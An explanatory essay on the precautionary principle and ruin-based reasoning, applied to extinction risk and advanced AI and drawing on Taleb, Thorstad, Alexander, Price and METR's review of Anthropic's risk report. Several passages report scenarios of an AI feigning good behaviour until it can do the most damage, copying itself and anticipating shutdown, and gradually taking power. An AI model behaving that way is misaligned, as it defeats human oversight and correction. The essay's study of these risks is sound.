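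Other critics ask whether we should also prepare for the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved that it doesn't exist. Taleb and his colleagues reply that even a real monster could only harm people at Loch Ness. Some far-fetched stories do involve global harm, such as the idea that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. Taleb and his colleagues treat the risk from such a small disturbance as practically zero because the planet has survived trillions of them.

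Sunstein's objection applies again when both options threaten ruin. The paper calls for precaution about both climate change and the large-scale use of nuclear power. If a country could replace coal only with a great deal of nuclear power, the principle would forbid both courses. Wind and solar power may offer a way out, but other such dilemmas may have no third option. Sunstein later supported special precautions against catastrophes, but warned in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that every option sometimes carries a risk of irreversible harm and that regulation can cause such harm.

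### Removing a threat instead of countering it

Taleb and his co-authors favour responding to a threat of ruin by removing its cause or putting up barriers that stop harm from spreading. They warn against adding something new to counteract the threat, because a new intervention acts on a system that nobody fully understands and may have side effects as large as the danger it was meant to prevent. They list medical treatments that went wrong in this way, including thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Applied to climate change, this advice favours burning less fuel over spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It also counts against any risky new technology whose advocates promise that it will protect us from other dangers, as some advocates of advanced AI do.

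This is a reasonable presumption. Humanity survived without most modern technologies for a very long time, which is some evidence that it still can. But removing a technology can also be dangerous once people depend on it, as a sudden end to synthetic fertiliser would be. And when the threat comes from nature, there may be no human activity to stop. Preventing an asteroid on course for Earth from hitting it, for example, would require a new intervention.

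### An infinite loss

The paper also contains a mathematical argument for refusing to weigh benefits against ruin. The authors measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as infinite. If an action has a chance p of causing ruin and otherwise brings a gain G, its expected value is

(1 − p) × G − p × ∞ = −∞

for any p above zero. No finite gain can compensate, however small p is. The same follows if the best estimate of p is zero but someone thinks there is a slight chance that the estimate is wrong.

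Treating extinction as an infinite loss, like the infinite penalty in logarithmic utility, leaves no way to rank options that all carry some risk of it. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 2 chance of wiping out humanity, and a mission to deflect it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a collision that does the same. Launching the mission and doing nothing get the same score, although launching is clearly better. Life's three billion years of survival may show that some risks are tiny, but a tiny probability multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite. When the authors treat such risks as practically zero, they replace the infinite-loss argument with a threshold below which risks don't count.

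A threshold is one of three possible repairs. The others are to choose whichever option has the lowest chance of ruin, or to treat ruin as a very large but finite loss. The table applies all three to the asteroid and to a physics experiment with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of destroying the world. Not running the experiment carries no risk.

| Rule | Asteroid mission | Physics experiment |
|---|---|---|
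| Infinite loss | no ranking | forbidden |
| Ignore chances of ruin below one in a million | launch | allowed if useful |
| Minimise the chance of ruin | launch | forbidden |
| Very large finite loss | launch | allowed if the benefit exceeds a quadrillionth of the loss |

The threshold gives sensible answers in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of ruin from a 50% chance, because both are above it. It also allows small risks to accumulate, even though the paper's main complaint about "one-off" risks was that people keep taking them. A thousand projects, each with a risk of ruin just under one in a million, together carry a risk of almost 0.1%.

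Stefánsson (2024) uses the Large Hadron Collider to raise another difficulty in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Before the European laboratory CERN switched the collider on in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, and a threshold would let CERN ignore them. But suppose that one more professor had agreed with Rössler and raised the estimated risk just above the threshold. No benefit could then have justified the experiment, although the danger had hardly changed. If the threshold is blurred to avoid this, each of many small increases in risk can look acceptable while their total clearly isn't.

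Minimising the chance of ruin does rank a 1% chance above a 50% chance. The philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel have defended such a rule, in which ordinary costs and benefits only break ties. But exact ties between tiny probabilities are rare, so ordinary benefits would hardly ever count. Under this rule, CERN would have had to cancel the experiment, because nobody could be completely certain that Rössler was wrong. The rule's defenders reply that it may work better in practice than standard calculations when nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely. That is plausible for large, poorly understood risks, but much less so for the collider.

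If ruin is a finite loss L, an action is worth taking when its benefit exceeds L multiplied by the chance of ruin that it adds. This rule handles both of the table's examples and avoids sudden jumps. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thinks the loss must be finite because we are "a finite species living on a finite planet". But this is cost-benefit analysis again, with a very heavy weight on extinction, and it needs the probability estimates that Taleb distrusts.

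### How much future is there to lose?

The size of L depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose there is a constant background risk r of extinction each year from all other causes. Adding up the chances of surviving one year, two years and so on gives the expected number of years still to come:

S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

The terms after the first equal the whole series multiplied by 1 − r, so the sum S satisfies S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)S. This gives S = (1 − r)/r, or about 1/r when r is small. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. If each year has a limited value, the loss from extinction is finite.

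"The Precautionary Principle" (2014) argues that a constant risk, however small, makes ruin certain in the end. This creates a problem for treating ruin as an infinite loss, because the future it would take away is then finite in expectation. That future could be infinite in expectation only if the background risk kept falling towards zero.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad does the same calculation using centuries. With a 20% risk per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century, and with a 0.1% risk it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. Thorstad then shows that halving the risk for this century alone is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A safer world has a longer future to protect, but halving its risk removes less danger, and the two effects cancel. The model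 also has the uncomfortable implication that an extra gamble with extinction does less expected harm in a more dangerous world, because there is less future to lose.

Many estimates of what is at stake ignore this background risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation applies to a cut in the cumulative risk over the billion years. The risk per century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many people who share Bostrom's concerns put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Nothing we do now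 is likely to control the risks of every later century.

The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the risk stays constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high, which would make the expected future at least 10,000 years long. Another reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly certain that the risk will never fall almost to zero. A 1% chance that it soon falls to one in a billion per year would alone add about 10 million years to the expected future. In the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that the idea of such a fall lacks the kind of evidence that global health charities can offer.

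The disagreement greatly changes the expected loss from a gamble with extinction. If humanity can expect 1,000 more years, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of about nine hours of its existence, or roughly 100,000 lifetimes at today's population. If it can expect 10 million years, the expected loss from the same gamble is ten years, or about a billion lifetimes.

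## How arguments about AI risk use the ruin rule

Few published arguments about the dangers of AI cite Taleb on ruin, though several reason similarly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a news agency that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026). Hunt and Yampolskiy, a lawyer and a computer scientist, think the odds are worse than in the usual game, with "a live round in almost every chamber" (*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, 2023). The philosopher Huw Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it (*Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2024). The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human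 extinction (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Hunt and Yampolskiy, Price, and Druzin and colleagues never mention Taleb. Druzin and colleagues rely on Sunstein, who criticizes strong precaution but accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The resemblance between these writers' arguments and Taleb's is poor evidence that he influenced them, because Russian roulette is an obvious comparison and the precautionary principle is decades older than the 2014 paper.

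Most direct citations of Taleb are informal. The forum post on longtermism combined Taleb with Peters, but it discussed gambles with humanity's future in general. After the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay on AI and betting in 2023, a reader, not Alexander, pointed out that *Skin in the Game* contains a similar argument.

### What Taleb and Read think of AI

Taleb has criticised AI on other grounds. According to CryptoNewz's *Black Swan Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning*, he asked ChatGPT for the Latin name of Saint Sassine and complained that it doesn't admit when it may not know an answer. In a Bloomberg interview in February 2026, he said that the rise in AI shares depended too much on a few firms and that investors were overestimating how long the leaders would stay ahead. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports that he also warned of bankruptcies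 among software companies and advised investors to hedge. The OECD recorded the warning as a possible economic harm in its public list of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies Due to AI* (2026).

Neither a chatbot's errors nor investors' losses threaten humanity with ruin. By Taleb's own standards, a wave of software bankruptcies might even be good for the economy. His advice to hedge against a crash doesn't carry over to extinction, because a hedge only helps an investor who survives to collect on it. So we can't tell from these remarks whether Taleb would apply the 2014 rule to advanced AI.

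Read, his coauthor, doubts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is coming. He worries more that AI will accelerate other crises. Someone who shares both views could still want strict limits on AI, but their case for those limits would depend on how much AI worsens dangers such as climate change.

### Alexander's bet with the whole civilisation

Alexander's essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization" replies to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had compared opponents of AI to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were preventing a catastrophe but may have caused one by keeping the world on coal.

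Alexander agrees about nuclear power. He argues that a full-speed programme might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved tens of thousands of people a year from diseases caused by air pollution. He thinks technology in general is a great bet, even though some inventions fail and do harm.

He then turns to the Kelly criterion. A gambler who stakes everything on a favourable bet every round has the highest average winnings but almost certainly ends up broke. So one should never stake everything, however good the bet.

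Most inventions put only part of civilisation at stake, and people can learn from the failures, but a technology that could destroy the world puts all of it at stake. Alexander concludes that a world that tried ten technologies with AI's odds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and would otherwise be dead.

That figure assumes a 50% chance of destruction each time. If the chance were 10%, the world would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and if it were 1%, about 90%. Several readers objected to this assumption. One pointed out that if the chance of a killer AI is one in a million and the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century is 10%, AI should hardly influence anyone's decisions. Others said that the anti-nuclear activists had also believed the whole world was at stake, so Alexander was assuming the difference he needed to establish. The Kelly criterion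 explains why nobody should stake everything, but it can't settle whether AI puts everything at stake.

Another objection was that AI development is a series of bets rather than a single one, with the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion each a separate bet. On this view, developers already do what the Kelly criterion recommends, which is to make a small bet, see how it turns out, and increase the stakes if it goes well.

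This describes AI well so far, and it works as long as someone can still respond after a failure. But splitting a risk into steps doesn't by itself shrink it. Ten systems that each carry a 1% chance of extinction together carry a 9.6% chance, nearly the same as one system that carries 10%. Learning between steps is what reduces the risk, and Alexander worries that a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage. If so, good results from weaker systems would be weak evidence about how the first system strong enough to win would behave.

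Some readers replied that refusing to build AI also stakes everything, because humanity would then face all its other dangers without AI's help. Others pointed out that a gambler can walk away from a casino, whereas a researcher who walks away from AI leaves it to people with fewer scruples. Russell thinks company leaders are in this position. Bove quotes him as saying that each of the main chief executives wants to disarm but can't do it "unilaterally", since competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. This pressure explains why appeals to individual companies achieve little, but it doesn't make the gamble any better for humanity. Russell takes it as a reason for governments to step in.

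### Could the harm spread, and could anyone undo it?

The 2014 rule applies only to harm that can spread through the whole system and can't be reversed. Most present uses of AI can't cause harm that spreads this way. If a chatbot invents a Latin name for a saint, it misleads one reader, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to assess that risk.

A system that could act on its own and copy itself would be different. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that nobody could simply switch off a superintelligent AI, because it would run in many copies on many computers and would anticipate attempts to stop it. Druzin and colleagues add that AI might become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that switching it off would itself do enormous damage. They also contrast nuclear weapons, which are hard to make and can be monitored during manufacture, with AI, which is code that anyone with enough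 computing power can run. Researchers can test how well a particular system copies itself or evades shutdown, so a regulator wouldn't have to treat all AI alike.

Druzin and colleagues contrast AI with climate change on irreversibility. Climate change unfolds slowly enough to allow some trial and error. If people lost control of an AI much more intelligent than they are, they might never regain it, so there may be only one chance to get control right.

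*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives reasons to think that many AI failures would stop short of human extinction. Developers may never deploy a dangerous system, or may restrict what it is allowed to do. Others may contain the failure, and even a worldwide catastrophe could leave enough people and knowledge to rebuild. How much these barriers reduce the risk depends on whether they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose there are four barriers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a deceptive system or a race between companies, tends to defeat all of them together, the chance could be close to 1 in 10.

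Taleb and colleagues say people should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin" as though it were inevitable, so the rule depends heavily on which risks count as genuine. They dismissed the risk from nose-scratching because the planet has long survived small disturbances, and there is no such record for superintelligence. But novelty doesn't show that a risk is large, and someone still has to explain how the harm would happen and why the barriers would fail. Ruin may also come without a single disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets aside the possibility that people gradually and permanently lose power to AI, which would count as ruin under most definitions.

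### Who has to show that AI is safe?

If advanced AI meets these tests, its developers have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy demand something similar and complain that companies have released their products without having to show that the products are safe. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, also wants the precautionary principle to guide decisions when the possible harm is so grave.

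The law doesn't clearly support this demand yet. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing it lacks sufficient international support. They still argue that reversal would be logical, because the developer has most of the information about the danger. Their better-established claim is that the right to life obliges states to act on serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," a diplomat from Vanuatu said when arguing for early action in the climate negotiations of 1991.

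The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would shift the burden of proof by banning the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Like the 2014 rule, the statement is strict about a narrow class of actions, and it leaves the rest of AI alone. It also replaces "near-certainty" with a condition that people could roughly check by asking scientists. The 2014 paper doesn't require public support, but the requirement seems reasonable when everyone would share the risk.

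Hunt and Yampolskiy don't think anyone could meet such a condition. They argue that controlling a superintelligent AI would require predicting and explaining its choices, which only someone as intelligent as the AI could do. They also argue that probabilistic confidence isn't enough when the stakes are this high. The first argument goes too far, because people can often verify a property of something without predicting everything it does. A guard can check that a cell door is locked without knowing what the prisoner is thinking. Rejecting probabilistic confidence would rule out nearly everything, since no physical system comes with absolute proof of safety.

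It is more useful to ask how good the evidence is for existing systems. The evaluation group METR examined some of that evidence in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

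An outside reviewer's best guess that the risk is low falls well short of near-certainty, though it might be good enough for an ordinary product. Limited capability can be a sound reason to accept a particular model, because a system too weak to cause ruin doesn't have to be trustworthy. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, and according to METR, the safeguards aren't yet good enough to replace it.

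Outside review matters because developers' own estimates can be far too low. Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price also suggests a figure for the acceptable risk, which the 2014 paper never does. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he would treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the species. Aaronson has said he would accept about a 2% chance of destroying the world, which is 200,000 times Price's limit, in return for a paradise in which AI had met all our needs and answered our biggest questions.

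Price's main argument, however, is about which risks deserve attention, and a risk can deserve attention at a lower probability than would justify a ban. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a good deal of research even if it didn't justify stopping anything. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imaginary disaster could be used to forbid almost any action, however improbable the disaster was. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

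### If not building AI is also dangerous

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thinks humanity is more likely to die out from building AI too slowly than from building it too fast. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*, he considers climate change, supervolcanoes and our own failure to act in the interest of survival greater threats than a runaway algorithm. If he is right, we can't use the infinite-loss argument to rank slow and fast development, because both carry some risk of ruin.

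Whether building AI makes humanity more likely to survive can depend on how many years are considered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction without AI is 0.1% a year. Building AI carries a one-time risk of 10%, but if humanity survives that, AI cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. The chance of surviving n years is then 0.999^n without AI and 0.9 × 0.9999^n with it.

| Years from now | Survival without AI | Survival with AI |
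|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 90% |
| 117 | 89% | 89% |
| 200 | 82% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 81% |

AI lowers the chance of survival for the first 117 years and raises it after that. Someone who wants to minimise the chance of ruin therefore has to specify a period, and over a long one Taleb's concern for survival favours building AI. Maximising humanity's expected number of years would favour it even more, because the expected future is about 1,000 years without AI and 9,000 with it. By that measure, building AI would be the better choice even if the one-time risk were almost 90%.

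These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI makes the world ten times safer permanently. If AI didn't lower the yearly risk at all, the gamble would be a bad one over any period. The results also depend on the background risk. If the yearly risk were 0.01% without AI, the most that Ng would allow, and 0.001% with it, the gamble would take about 1,170 years to break even.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He considers the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. For them, a substantial risk might be worth taking. But the surgery comparison is much weaker for humanity as a whole, which replaces its members as they die. With the invented numbers, humanity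 has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year without superintelligence, so it has time to wait for a safer way to build it.

Waiting is also the best reply to Bach. The table compares building AI now with never building it, but people could build it later. If they waited ten years and used the time to make AI safer, they would face ten more years at the higher background risk, which multiplies their chance of survival by (0.999/0.9999)^10, or about 0.991. The delay would still improve their overall chance of survival if it cut the one-time risk from 10% to below about 9.2%, a reduction of just over 0.8 percentage points. If ten years of safety research halved the one-time risk to 5%, the chance of surviving 200 years would rise from 88% to 92%.

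Delaying AI also postpones its benefits, and economists have tried to work out how much people should give up for safety. Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, faster growth justifies very little risk of extinction, but people should accept considerably more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny risk of extinction. The planner would give up the most when AI is expected to bring fast growth and future welfare counts for nearly as much as present welfare, because extinction would then destroy the most welfare.

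The case for delay holds only if waiting reduces the risk. If one country paused while its rivals carried on, the one-time risk might not fall, and it could rise if the rivals were less careful. Even a worldwide pause would achieve little if researchers could learn how to control advanced AI only by building it. With the numbers above, each year of waiting has to lower the one-time risk by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. That seems a modest requirement for a coordinated pause with serious safety research, but a pause with neither coordination nor such research might not meet it.
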